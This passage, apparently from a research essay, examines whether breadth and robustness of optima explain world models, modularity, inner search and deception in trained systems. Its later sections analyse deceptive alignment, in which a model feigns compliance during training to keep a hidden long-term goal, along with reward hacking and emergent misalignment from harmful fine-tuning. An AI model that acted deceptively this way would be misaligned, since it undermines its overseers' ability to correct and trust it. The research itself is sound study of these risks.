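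The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1 and earns 1 if it is right. We don't know p, the probability that Y is 1 without intervention. We tell the agent that we will force Y to be 1 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so the probability that Y is 1 becomes q + (1 − q)p. An optimal agent switches its bet from 0 to 1 when this reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2.

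We then repeat the test with another variable, X, forced to be 1. If the agent now switches at q = 1/6, the probability of Y has risen to 0.4, so X is a cause of Y. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch slightly too early or too late, so the first test would show only that p lies between 0.16 and 0.24.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret under such interventions for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Low regret across these environments is therefore equivalent to knowledge of the causal model, in the sense that one can compute either from the other.

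Richens and Everitt assume much stronger robustness than Wentworth does. If we consider only small changes in the betting example, with q up to 0.1, the agent always bets on 0, and we can infer only that p is at most 0.44. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less.

The theorems also assume low regret, so they don't show that training produces it. They support the commenter in one respect, since an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. If shape and background always agree in the training photographs, the data don't determine which of the two will still predict the animal after a change. A learner that is robust to such a change must have trained on more varied data or have an inductive bias that happens to favour the right input.

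### World models from varied goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment. Its theorem concerns robustness to new tasks, because the goals vary while the environment stays the same.

The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. At least two actions are available, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action leads from one given state to another. The error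 of this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and at most 0.0075 for n = 10,001. So even an agent that fails often must have accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01 and n = 101, the permitted error is 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent may act as if the event never happens.

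The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, so the agent's choice indicates which way is more likely to succeed. For example, one way could require an action to produce a certain result at most k times in 100 attempts, and the other more than k times. If the agent's choice changes when k reaches about 30, the result has a probability of about 0.3.

Richens and colleagues proved, however, that an agent that cares only about the next step reveals nothing useful about the size of the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. Its choices show which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either one is.

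In experiments, the error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle longer goals, and the method still worked for agents that violated the theorem's assumption about their success rate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks. It replaces the single requirement for all goals with separate guarantees for individual transitions, so an agent that is highly reliable on some short goals must have accurate information about the transitions those goals involve.

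These theorems resemble the selection theorems Wentworth wanted, since they derive what a system must contain from how well it performs in varied conditions, whatever its architecture. But the system contains a model only in the weak sense that an outsider can compute one from its behaviour, so the 2025 theorem covers the enormous lookup table from the first section as well as the planner. Neither proof uses the breadth of an optimum.

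### When flatness does bring robustness

Some changes in the environment have much the same effect as a small change in the parameters, so flatness and robustness to those changes should go together. Lee and Yoon (2025) studied such a case in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a network, called the policy, chooses actions, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. They call an optimum flat if the expected total reward stays exactly the same for all parameter changes of length up to E. A policy is action-robust if the expected total reward stays the same when something disturbs every action by up to Δ.

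Their proof assumes that the policy picks each action from a bell curve of fixed width, whose centre the network computes. A small parameter change ε moves the centre by about Jε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the centre with respect to the parameters. Moving the centre has the same effect as adding a disturbance to the action. If the reward doesn't respond to the parameter change, it doesn't respond to the matching disturbance either. Lee and Yoon conclude that a flat optimum is action-robust, with

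Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + terms of order E²,

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a parameter change.

This formula does not guarantee robustness, because it gives an upper bound on Δ and a guarantee needs a lower bound. Suppose a robot has two motors and the parameters affect only one of them. Then ‖J‖E can be large even though flatness gives no information about disturbances to the other motor. If the network's last layer has an adjustable constant for each motor, parameter changes can imitate any small steady disturbance, but perhaps not one that varies from moment to moment.

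The factor ‖J‖ helps with rescaling. In the (ab − 1)² example, the loss rises by a given amount over a distance about seven times shorter at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but the output is also about seven times as sensitive to the parameters, so the product of distance and sensitivity is nearly the same at both points. Robustness to disturbed actions therefore depends on this product, not on flatness alone.

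*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lets the reward fall by a fixed tolerance instead of requiring it to stay exactly constant. It applies the result to language models, which can learn to exploit errors in the reward they train on. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a similar connection between flat minima and robustness to uncertain dynamics, in agents whose training encourages random actions.

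Lee and Yoon offer only an informal argument about changes in the laws of the environment or in the reward, but they did test such changes. They trained three simulated bodies to move, using the standard algorithm PPO with and without SAM, the method from the previous section that lowers sharpness along with the loss. They trained both versions only in the normal environment, then added noise to the actions or made the torso 20 per cent heavier.

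| Simulated body | Largest Hessian eigenvalue, PPO → with SAM | Reward lost to action noise | Reward lost with a heavier torso |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 → 276 | 69% → 24% | 20% → 5% |
| Hopper | 131 → 81 | 54% → 39% | 52% → none |
| Walker2d | 7,240 → 272 | 88% → 60% | 84% → none |

The flatter policies were more robust in every column, even though neither version was trained under the changed conditions. This is the by-product the commenter had in mind. SAM also beat RARL, which trains an agent against an adversary that disturbs it. When Lee and Yoon reduced ground friction by 12 per cent on Walker2d, the RARL policy lost 36 per cent of its reward and the SAM policy lost none.

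It is less clear that flatness caused the improvement. The policies trained with SAM also earned more reward in the normal environment, so SAM changed more than their robustness. On Hopper it lowered the sharpness by only about 40 per cent, yet the drop in reward from a heavier torso disappeared. The gains also depended on how large a parameter change SAM guards against. On Hopper, the smallest settings brought little benefit, and the largest made training unstable.

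A simpler task from Lee and Yoon shows why flatness could help with physical disturbances. An agent had to reach a goal beyond two obstacles separated by a narrow gap. Ordinary PPO tended to take the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while PPO with SAM kept a safer distance. A small parameter change and a small push both move the agent sideways, so keeping that distance protects against both. In the photograph example, no small parameter change has the same effect as putting a cow on sand, so flatness gives no protection.

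## Does breadth or robustness explain why evolved and trained systems are modular?

*The Plan* lists modularity first among the properties that informal arguments derive from broad and robust optima. Wentworth had asked in *Evolution of Modularity* why organisms are highly modular when simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs. In organisms, for example, protein subunits keep their function when fused to other proteins, and changes to particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. He offered separate explanations based on interfaces, the containment of damage, and changing environments, and each needs a different definition of breadth or robustness.

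### How to tell whether a system is modular

A modular system has many links inside its parts and few between them. The usual measure, Q, comes from graph theory. For a given division of the nodes into groups, Q is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were placed at random but each node kept the same number of links. Researchers look for the division with the highest Q.

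Suppose six nodes form two triangles joined by one link. Six of the seven links, or 86 per cent, lie inside a triangle, compared with an expected 50 per cent, so Q is 0.36. If all six nodes count as one group, Q is zero.

To treat a neural network as a graph, one first has to decide what counts as a link. If large weights count as strong links, rescaling a network's layers can change its Q without changing its function. A link may also carry no information, because a negative bias keeps its unit switched off or because another link cancels it. One research group had reported modularity in modern image networks, but according to one of its members, a different measure showed no more modularity than chance would produce.

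Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and a third researcher faced this problem in 2022, when they began a project on modularity at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Wentworth was their mentor. In a series of posts under the heading *Selection Theorems*, they set out to find a few theorems that would specify when modularity arises in any selected system.

They thought a good measure should track the flow of information. Measuring how much information two parts share is not enough. If a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture by two separate computations, the results will be correlated because ducks cast shadows. They proposed replacing one part's activity with values that it often takes but that are unrelated to the current input, then measuring how the other part responds. When they published the idea, they had checked it only in a thought experiment with coin tosses.

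### Do narrow interfaces create more free directions?

Suppose one part of a system has many parameters but passes only a few numbers to the rest. Wentworth argued that many changes inside this part would not affect those numbers, so the system would be at a broad optimum.

The number of training inputs also affects how many such changes exist. If a part has 20 parameters and passes on one number, keeping that number fixed for one input leaves 19 free directions. Keeping it fixed for 10 inputs generally leaves 10, and for 20 or more it generally leaves none.

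A non-modular system can also have as many free directions as a modular one. Suppose two parts like this, with 20 parameters each, add their numbers to give the system's output, and training uses 10 examples. Each part has 10 internal free directions, for a total of 20. The loss depends only on the sum, so a change in one part can also offset a change in the other, which brings the total to 30 (40 parameters minus 10 constraints). A model with 40 parameters, one output and no separate parts normally has at least 30 as well. If breadth means the dimension of the solution set, the argument shows where some of the free directions are, but not that modular systems have more of them.

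Separation may still help in a way that this count misses. If two changes each leave the output of their own part intact, they are also harmless together. In a tangled system, two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together, as with the loss u²v² at u = v = 0. The Hessian at that point is zero, just as it would be if u and v could vary freely together, but the learning coefficient is ½ instead of 0. The interface argument therefore works better if breadth means a low learning coefficient, unless the tangled system has enough extra free directions to offset this advantage.

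*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to have more freedom of this kind, and bases a method for finding modules on that argument. It uses a version of the learning coefficient that allows a small, fixed change in the network's behaviour on its training data.

They also identified structures inside a network that create free directions. One is a layer whose activations span fewer dimensions than it has units. If the activations of a 10-unit layer span only eight dimensions and the layer feeds another layer of 10, the weights between them have 20 free directions. Narrow interfaces create free directions in this way, but so does any network that passes on fewer variables, whether or not it has separate parts.

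Another source of freedom is a block of ReLUs that are all on for exactly the same inputs. The network can mix their signals in one layer and undo the mixing in the next. If nothing else restricts or duplicates this freedom, a block of s units gives s² free directions. One block of 10 then gives 100, twice as many as two blocks of five, so this count favours networks that perform fewer distinct operations over networks that divide into parts.

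Bushnaq and colleagues showed that both kinds of freedom allow simple ReLU networks to be described with sparser interactions. Each free direction beyond those that every ReLU network has allows a description with at least one fewer interaction between variables in neighbouring layers. But sparse interactions don't necessarily form modules. Two layers of 10 units have 100 possible links, and splitting them into two modules, each with five units from each layer, requires 50 particular links to be missing. Removing 50 links at random will almost certainly not separate the units this way.

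### Does separation contain the damage?

Wentworth called his argument from damage more questionable. Most parameters in a modular system affect only one part, so a random change usually harms only one part, and performance stays high if the system can cope with the loss. But systems often can't cope with losing a part. An animal, for example, can't survive without its heart.

For small changes, breadth in this argument must mean that changing one parameter at a time does little harm on average. Under squared error, the trace of the Hessian measures this harm. Suppose a small mutation shifts one of a modular system's ten outputs by 1, giving a total squared error of 1. If the mutation shifts all ten outputs of a tangled system by 1, the error is 10, and the modular system is broader. But if the tangled system spreads a total shift of 1 evenly over its ten outputs, each moves by 0.1, the total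 error is 0.1, and the tangled system is broader.

The argument therefore holds if a parameter that affects more outputs still affects each one about as strongly, but we can't assume this in general. Wentworth's determinant calculation was meant to support the same conclusion, but it contained the sign error discussed earlier. When the condition holds, we have some reason to expect search to favour modular systems, because large populations favour genotypes that tolerate mutations and equal label noise favours a low trace.

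Charlie Steiner, in a comment, suspected that Wentworth had the evolution of body plans backwards. In his view, biological modules allow small mutations to cause large changes, such as an entire extra body segment, that are not automatically bad. Selection would then favour modules with simple interfaces because evolution can copy and paste them successfully, rather than because they hide the effects of mutations. He called this a reverse sort of robustness, in which a small genetic change is enough to respond to a new environment.

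An organism can have both properties, because most mutations can be harmless while a few rearrange whole parts. But if modules exist because of those few mutations, breadth doesn't explain them. Altenberg (2005) argued that the advantages people attribute to modularity depend on how well the ways an organism can vary match the changes that selection favors, not on modularity itself. For example, if longer legs help an animal only when all four grow together, one gene that lengthens all of them is more useful than a separate gene for each leg.

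### Goals that change in modular ways

The best-known support for the environmental explanation is an experiment by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005). They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a grid four pixels wide and two pixels high. When the goal was always to report whether both halves contained a pattern, the resulting networks had no clear modules. When the goal switched every few cycles between "both halves" and "either half", the networks developed one module for each half and a small final part that combined their answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch.

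Kashtan and Alon reported a similar effect in logic circuits. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, when the goal stayed constant, even initially modular networks quickly evolved connections that made them fitter but less modular.

The experiment selected for adaptability rather than robustness to a varying environment. No network could satisfy both goals, because if only the left half contains a pattern, the correct answer is "no" under one goal and "yes" under the other, and the networks received no signal about which goal applied. Selection instead favoured networks that were only a few mutations away from a solution to the other goal. Wentworth took the experiment as evidence that modularity comes from robustness to a varying environment, but an optimum can be adaptable without being robust.

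Robustness in Wentworth's sense can favour separation when a single system can work in every environment. In the photograph example from the previous section, the weights (1, 0) are the only solution that works both when the inputs agree and when they disagree, and they include no link from the irrelevant input. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model of changing goals that is simple enough to solve exactly. The model suggests how changing goals could have made evolution much faster in earlier simulations.

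The 2022 group tried to turn the adaptability argument into a theorem. They called a change of goal modular if one network does well on the first goal, another does well on the second, and the two networks differ only in a single submodule. If that submodule contains a tenth of the parameters, a search after the goal changes has only a tenth as many dimensions to explore. A commenter objected that a large network often needs only a tenth of its parameters for a task, so one could treat that tenth as the submodule and any change of goal would count as modular.

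The group also tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment, but their networks became non-modular under both constant and alternating goals. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method didn't alter this result. However, they used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original experiment did, and they didn't repeat the experiment with logic circuits.

One explanation they considered was that a tangled network may happen to need even fewer changes than a modular one for a particular switch, so repeating that switch would select for tangled networks. To prevent this, they proposed using a large set of goals that share the same subproblems and never repeating a goal.

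A reader tried a version of this with pairs of handwritten digits, x and y. Some networks learned to predict x + y, and others learned to predict ax + by, with a and b changing every 10 passes through the data. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the networks' internal activity changed relative to its size. The change averaged 0.68 with the constant goal and 0.55 with varying goals, so the networks trained on varying goals kept the two digits slightly more separate. But each figure came from only about four runs, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

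Results from biology are also mixed. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks with alternating targets, but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes affected fitness. An early study found that bacterial species from more variable environments had more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions that evidence.

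Modularity may not require goals that change. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that it evolves when one genotype has to produce several patterns of gene activity, for instance in different parts of the body. An organism then has to gain new patterns without losing the old ones, even if the environment never changes.

### Connection costs as a rival explanation

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether selection for lower connection cost makes networks modular, an explanation that depends on neither breadth nor robustness. They evolved networks on a similar eight-pixel task for 25,000 generations with a constant goal. In 50 trials, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, it also favoured a lower connection cost, measured as the sum of the squared connection lengths, but the cost affected selection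 only 25 per cent of the time.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues took networks that already performed perfectly and changed the goal once. The networks with a connection cost adapted much faster, although selection had never rewarded adaptability. Adding alternating goals made networks with a connection cost even more modular.

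Perfect networks existed at many levels of modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favour the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest costs were all highly modular. Mutations occurred in the trials both with and without the cost, so any selection for tolerance of mutations could have acted in both. Without the cost, it never separated the left and right inputs. This doesn't rule out an effect of breadth, because selection for tolerance depends on population size and mutation rate.

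Sparse wiring itself probably accounts for some of the increase in Q. Clune and colleagues found that random networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, and that connection costs raised Q even on a task with no separate subproblems. The separation of left and right inputs is stronger evidence, since it matches the structure of the task. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports later simulations in which connection costs also produced a hierarchy of nested modules.

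The best biological evidence for selection against costly connections comes from blood vessels and nervous systems. Clune and colleagues left open how far such selection applies to networks of genes or proteins. Other accounts don't require modularity to have any advantage. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists several in which modularity is a side effect of something else, such as gene duplication.

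Long connections don't impose the same burden on an artificial network running on an ordinary computer. Weight decay may have a similar effect, but Clune and colleagues did not test it. The 2022 group was nearly certain that connection costs contribute to modularity in biology, but doubted that they fully explain it, partly because some artificial networks appear modular without them. The strength of that evidence depends on how modularity is measured, which is disputed.

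### From explaining modules to finding them

The group also asked whether modular solutions are broader than non-modular ones. They reported that this seemed to be true in simple networks on the pixel task, but gave no figures and asked others to repeat the test. They had not found the general theorem they wanted.

Bushnaq's later work moved towards interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. In the 2024 paper on free directions, he and his colleagues wanted to remove those directions from the description of a network to make its real structure easier to see. They reported that a follow-up method, described in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), worked on toy models but much less well on large language models.

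Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead split a network's parameters into components that add up to the original values. A component can span several layers, so it can capture mechanisms that earlier methods cannot find because they factorise one weight matrix at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed this approach further, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version to language models.

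The latest paper describes the components as a different set of coordinates for the network's parameters, and presents this as an advantage because the method assumes less than its rivals about the form computations take in a network. These components need not be groups of neurons with few links between the groups, so a network with low Q can still have them. The method starts from a trained network and doesn't explain why training would favour separate parts.

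## Do claims about goal-directed or deceptive AI rest on breadth?

People also informally infer goal-directedness from breadth and robustness. AI safety researchers make related claims about models that behave well in training only to serve other aims, and about models that behave harmfully on other topics after harmful training on one. All these claims assume that training is biased toward some solutions, but they don't all assume the same bias.

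### Why varied environments might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on the system's structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

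A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Its objective can differ from the one that training rewards. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead, and the difference will only show when it meets a blue door.

Their main argument for expecting such systems has three premises:

1. The environment contains many different situations, and each needs its own course of action.
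2. Training has to spread its effort over all the situations, whereas a search at run time can concentrate on the current one.
3. Training finds the division of labour that performs best.

It follows that training in a sufficiently varied environment produces systems that search. Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model that measures effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. Training supplies P bits in total, and there are N situations. Building in a search worth x bits costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the situations, so each situation receives

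(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 5x². The best amount of search then grows with N until it uses up the whole budget.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 1 |

This model doesn't cover the breadth of an optimum, because its formula has no term for what happens when the parameters change. It rewards performance in the N situations that training includes, whereas Wentworth's definition of robustness requires performance after the environment changes. He nonetheless took the argument to show that robust optima tend to involve agents.

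A commenter on a later post by Wentworth suggested a way to narrow this gap. If training rarely repeats an example, almost every example is a new situation, so the ordinary loss already rewards systems that cope with novelty. Wentworth agreed that the point was important. The argument still covers only the kinds of novelty that the training data contain.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy. It assumes that situations have nothing in common that a fixed rule could exploit, and that the amount of optimization needed to build a search doesn't depend on N. They also admit that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

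The premise that training finds the best division of labour depends on breadth in the sense of Wentworth's December wording, which concerns access to an optimum. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs a path to the search algorithm along which performance improves nearly all the way. But a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. This counts against inner search unless a system can acquire search gradually.

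### Does training favour search because it is compact?

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument based on compression. Suppose the route through a maze passes 10,000 junctions, each with two exits. A list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze may take far fewer. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce the general program from a single maze.

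Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that description length ignores how much computation a program uses. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order is very short but very slow. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. But a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and any search uses up computation that could have gone into better rules of thumb.

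Search can require a lot of computation. If evaluating one candidate action takes 1 per cent of the network's computation budget, the network can compare at most 100 candidates. Choosing the best of 100 supplies about 6.6 bits in the sense of the model above, and each further bit doubles the computation needed.

Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Search may be worthwhile in random mazes, which offer few shortcuts. Evolution is also more likely than gradient descent to favour compact designs, because a genome has to specify a whole brain indirectly. His argument doesn't rule out goal-directed systems that don't compare candidates, such as a thermostat that acts on the difference between the current and desired temperature.

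Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. He defined general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't list whole plans and compare them. They notice that free time is the tightest constraint, find a gap in the calendar, then pick a shop near wherever they will be.

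Such shortcuts can come from a general method. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length helps us choose which passages to explore first. Search is also recursive. A program that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so it needs only one copy of a procedure that accepts any goal.

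Vendrov found much of this persuasive and said it had moved him substantially towards expecting efficient search algorithms inside trained models. He thought the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same computation, and not to transformers. That restriction matters less for transformers that write out their reasoning, because they apply the same layers for every word they write.

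### The disagreement about volume

The two still disagreed about whether training favours compact policies at all, and Wentworth used breadth to argue that it does. He argued that a policy which needs fewer parameters fills more of parameter space (see the section on solution sets), so training is more likely to find it.

Vendrov thought that gradient descent with weight decay favours parameters with a small total size, which need not have a short description. He also argued that if large volume came from unused parameters, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. He said they managed a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply.

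Bushnaq answered that an optimum with half its directions completely flat would already be very broad. He added that free directions need not line up with individual parameters that could be deleted. In the earlier loss (ab − 1)², for example, one of the two directions is free at every solution, but setting either parameter to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1.

The volume argument also doesn't require models to be very compressible, because it compares solutions with one another. Suppose each parameter that a policy uses has to be right to one part in a thousand. A policy that uses 10 fewer parameters than another then has 10³⁰ times the volume, even if both use almost all of a billion parameters.

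In another exchange, Vladimir Nesov argued that simple behaviours fill more volume, so a search that starts from a random point tends to end at one of them. Vendrov gave the counterexample of a model that consists of a single square matrix. He accepted that a behaviour that discards some of the input can fill more volume than any one behaviour that preserves all of it. But behaviours that preserve all of the input are so much more numerous that a random matrix almost certainly produces one of them. The volume of each individual behaviour therefore doesn't determine which kind a random draw produces.

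Earlier sections also give reasons to doubt the step from compactness to search. Training on XOR usually didn't find the solutions with the most flat directions, and a system with a backup component can be broader than one with an idle component. The world-model theorems don't justify that step, because they don't show whether a capable agent searches.

Even a proof that broad optima contain general problem-solvers would leave the safety question partly open. Vendrov suspected that systems that compare many candidates are more likely than other equally capable systems to fail catastrophically in new conditions. Wentworth's definition of a general problem-solver includes some systems that compare few candidates or none, so the proof might not apply to the systems that worried Vendrov.

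### Deceptive alignment when the path matters

A deceptively aligned model has an aim of its own and behaves well in training because good behaviour helps it keep that aim. During training, it acts exactly like a model that shares the trainers' aim. Both models have the same training loss, so which one we get depends on inductive bias.

Evan Hubinger analysed this choice in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. He assumed that training eventually becomes so demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands the training objective. He then compared three kinds of model that would perform equally well:

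- an internally aligned model, which has the training objective as its own goal;
- a corrigibly aligned model, whose goal is to find out what its trainers want and do it;
- a deceptively aligned model, which has some unrelated long-term goal and complies for its sake.

Hubinger was unsure how much the outcome of training depends on the route it takes, so he considered two extreme cases. In one, path dependence is high, so runs with the same data can end with very different models. The copies of BERT discussed earlier support this case, since they failed at very different rates.

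In this case, he expected a model to begin with rough proxies for its objective. For example, the reward in one video game was a gold coin that always lay at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. As training continued, the model would also learn about the world, including the training process itself. Eventually it would understand the objective more accurately than its proxies captured it, and training could improve performance by connecting this understanding to its actions.

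Hubinger thought training could produce a deceptive model more easily than an internally aligned or corrigible one. To produce an internally aligned model, training has to correct the proxies one case at a time, with smaller gains each time. To produce a corrigible model, it has to specify exactly whose wishes count, and an imprecise specification leaves the model following the wrong target, like a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. But if a proxy becomes a long-term goal, the model can use its existing planning ability to work out that complying now will help it later.

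This version of the argument depends on how steep and how short the paths to each kind of model are, and almost not at all on the width of the optimum at the end. Hubinger added that deception is stable, because the content of the goal no longer affects performance once the model complies for instrumental reasons. The loss would then stay flat as the parameters that encode the goal vary, as long as they still encode some long-term goal, though weight decay could change those parameters.

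### Counting deceptive models

If path dependence is low, similar training runs reach essentially the same solution, and general properties such as simplicity determine which one. Hubinger leaned slightly towards thinking that path dependence is low. He cited the comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling discussed earlier, and cases in which networks first memorise arithmetic examples and much later learn the exact rule.

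He then gave a counting argument:

1. Many different long-term goals would make a model comply during training, whereas very few goals amount to sharing the training objective.
2. The more models there are of some kind, the fewer bits it takes to pick out one of them.
3. Training favours the kind that takes the fewest bits to pick out.

The conclusion is that training favours deceptive models. Breadth matters when we decide whether to count functions or parameter settings, because far more parameter settings compute some functions than others. Suppose a million deceptive functions and one aligned function all fit the training data, and random initial weights produce them with the following probabilities.

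| | Deceptive | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Volume of each function | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total volume | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose there are a million deceptive functions and one aligned function, and each deceptive function takes up a ten-millionth as much parameter volume as the aligned one. If every function is equally likely, the odds favor deception by a million to one. If every parameter setting is equally likely, the odds favor the aligned function by 10 to 1, because the deceptive functions together take up only a tenth of its volume. With a billion deceptive functions of the same size, and still assuming equally likely parameter settings, the odds would favor deception by 100 to 1. So we need both the number of functions and their volumes to estimate the odds of deception.

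Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence suggests that volume is the right measure. If SGD behaves like random sampling from the initial weights, it finds each function with probability proportional to its volume. The number of functions then affects the outcome only through their total volume.

He also gave a version that uses description length directly. He divided a model into a world model, a planning procedure and an objective, and argued that the first two must be much the same in all three kinds of model. An aligned model's objective gets longer as the training objective gets more complicated, while a deceptive model can always use the simplest long-term goal available. He compared whole classes by their simplest members.

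That shortcut can fail when volume is the measure. In the table, the deceptive class has a million times the volume of any one member, so comparing the largest member of each class would give odds of 10 million to 1 for alignment instead of the correct 10 to 1.

A commenter questioned whether the objective is the part that varies. To comply, a deceptive model also has to locate the training objective in its world model. If it can do that easily, perhaps a corrigible model could use the same pointer as its goal. Hubinger's talk gives a partial answer, which is that the deceptive model doesn't need to store a pointer in its weights because it can work out what the trainers want each time it acts.

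But this takes extra computation, and Hubinger accepted that a preference for fast models would make deception less likely. He doubted that such a preference could be strong enough in practice. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit their training data had the worst loss on new data. He took this to suggest that engineers who want good generalisation will move away from a preference for speed.

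Vendrov's objection also applies here. Hubinger assumes that every kind of model in the comparison has a planning procedure, so anyone who doubts that training produces inner search should also doubt this assumption.

Total volume would show which kind of solution training finds only if training resembled random sampling closely enough. The perceptron theorems prove that it need not, since reliable, stable algorithms there find solutions that make up a vanishing share of the total. Peleg and Hein's experiments show that volume can account for one effect of a network's architecture but not another. Neither result is evidence for deception or for alignment. They mean that a count of solutions, or even a correct total of their volumes, is not enough to tell which solution a particular training process reaches.

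Hubinger's best guess was that gradient descent produces deceptive models by default in both cases. He was unsure whether the gap was closer to 10 bits, which a modest change in training might overcome, or to 10,000. In the table, deception is about 3.3 bits behind.

### The general and the narrow solution in emergent misalignment

Arguments about deception mostly concern models that nobody can yet compare directly. Emergent misalignment allows a more direct test. It occurs when a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. "Broad" misalignment here refers to the range of subjects, not the shape of the loss around a solution.

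In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice tends to make it generally misaligned, when it could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of such advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

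The narrow solution was hard to obtain. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues mixed in good advice from other fields, general misalignment still appeared even when only one in six examples was bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss for how far the model's answers on other subjects moved from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The penalty had to be strong, because with a weaker one general misalignment seemed to be absent but reappeared when they scaled up the fine-tuned parameters.

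They compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups. One trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The other two trained LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices, A and B. One adapter had rank 1, the smallest possible, and the other had rank 32.

To measure stability, they replaced the trained parameters x with

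x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this turns x without changing its length. With ε = 0.1, the new parameters keep 99.5 per cent of x and point about 6 degrees away from it. The loss on the bad medical advice rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one in all three set-ups.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues called a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with small parameters. They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed larger parameters, and even at their best size they had a higher loss than the general solutions.

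Finally, they started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The steering vector and the adapters all returned to general misalignment.

### Did stability make the difference?

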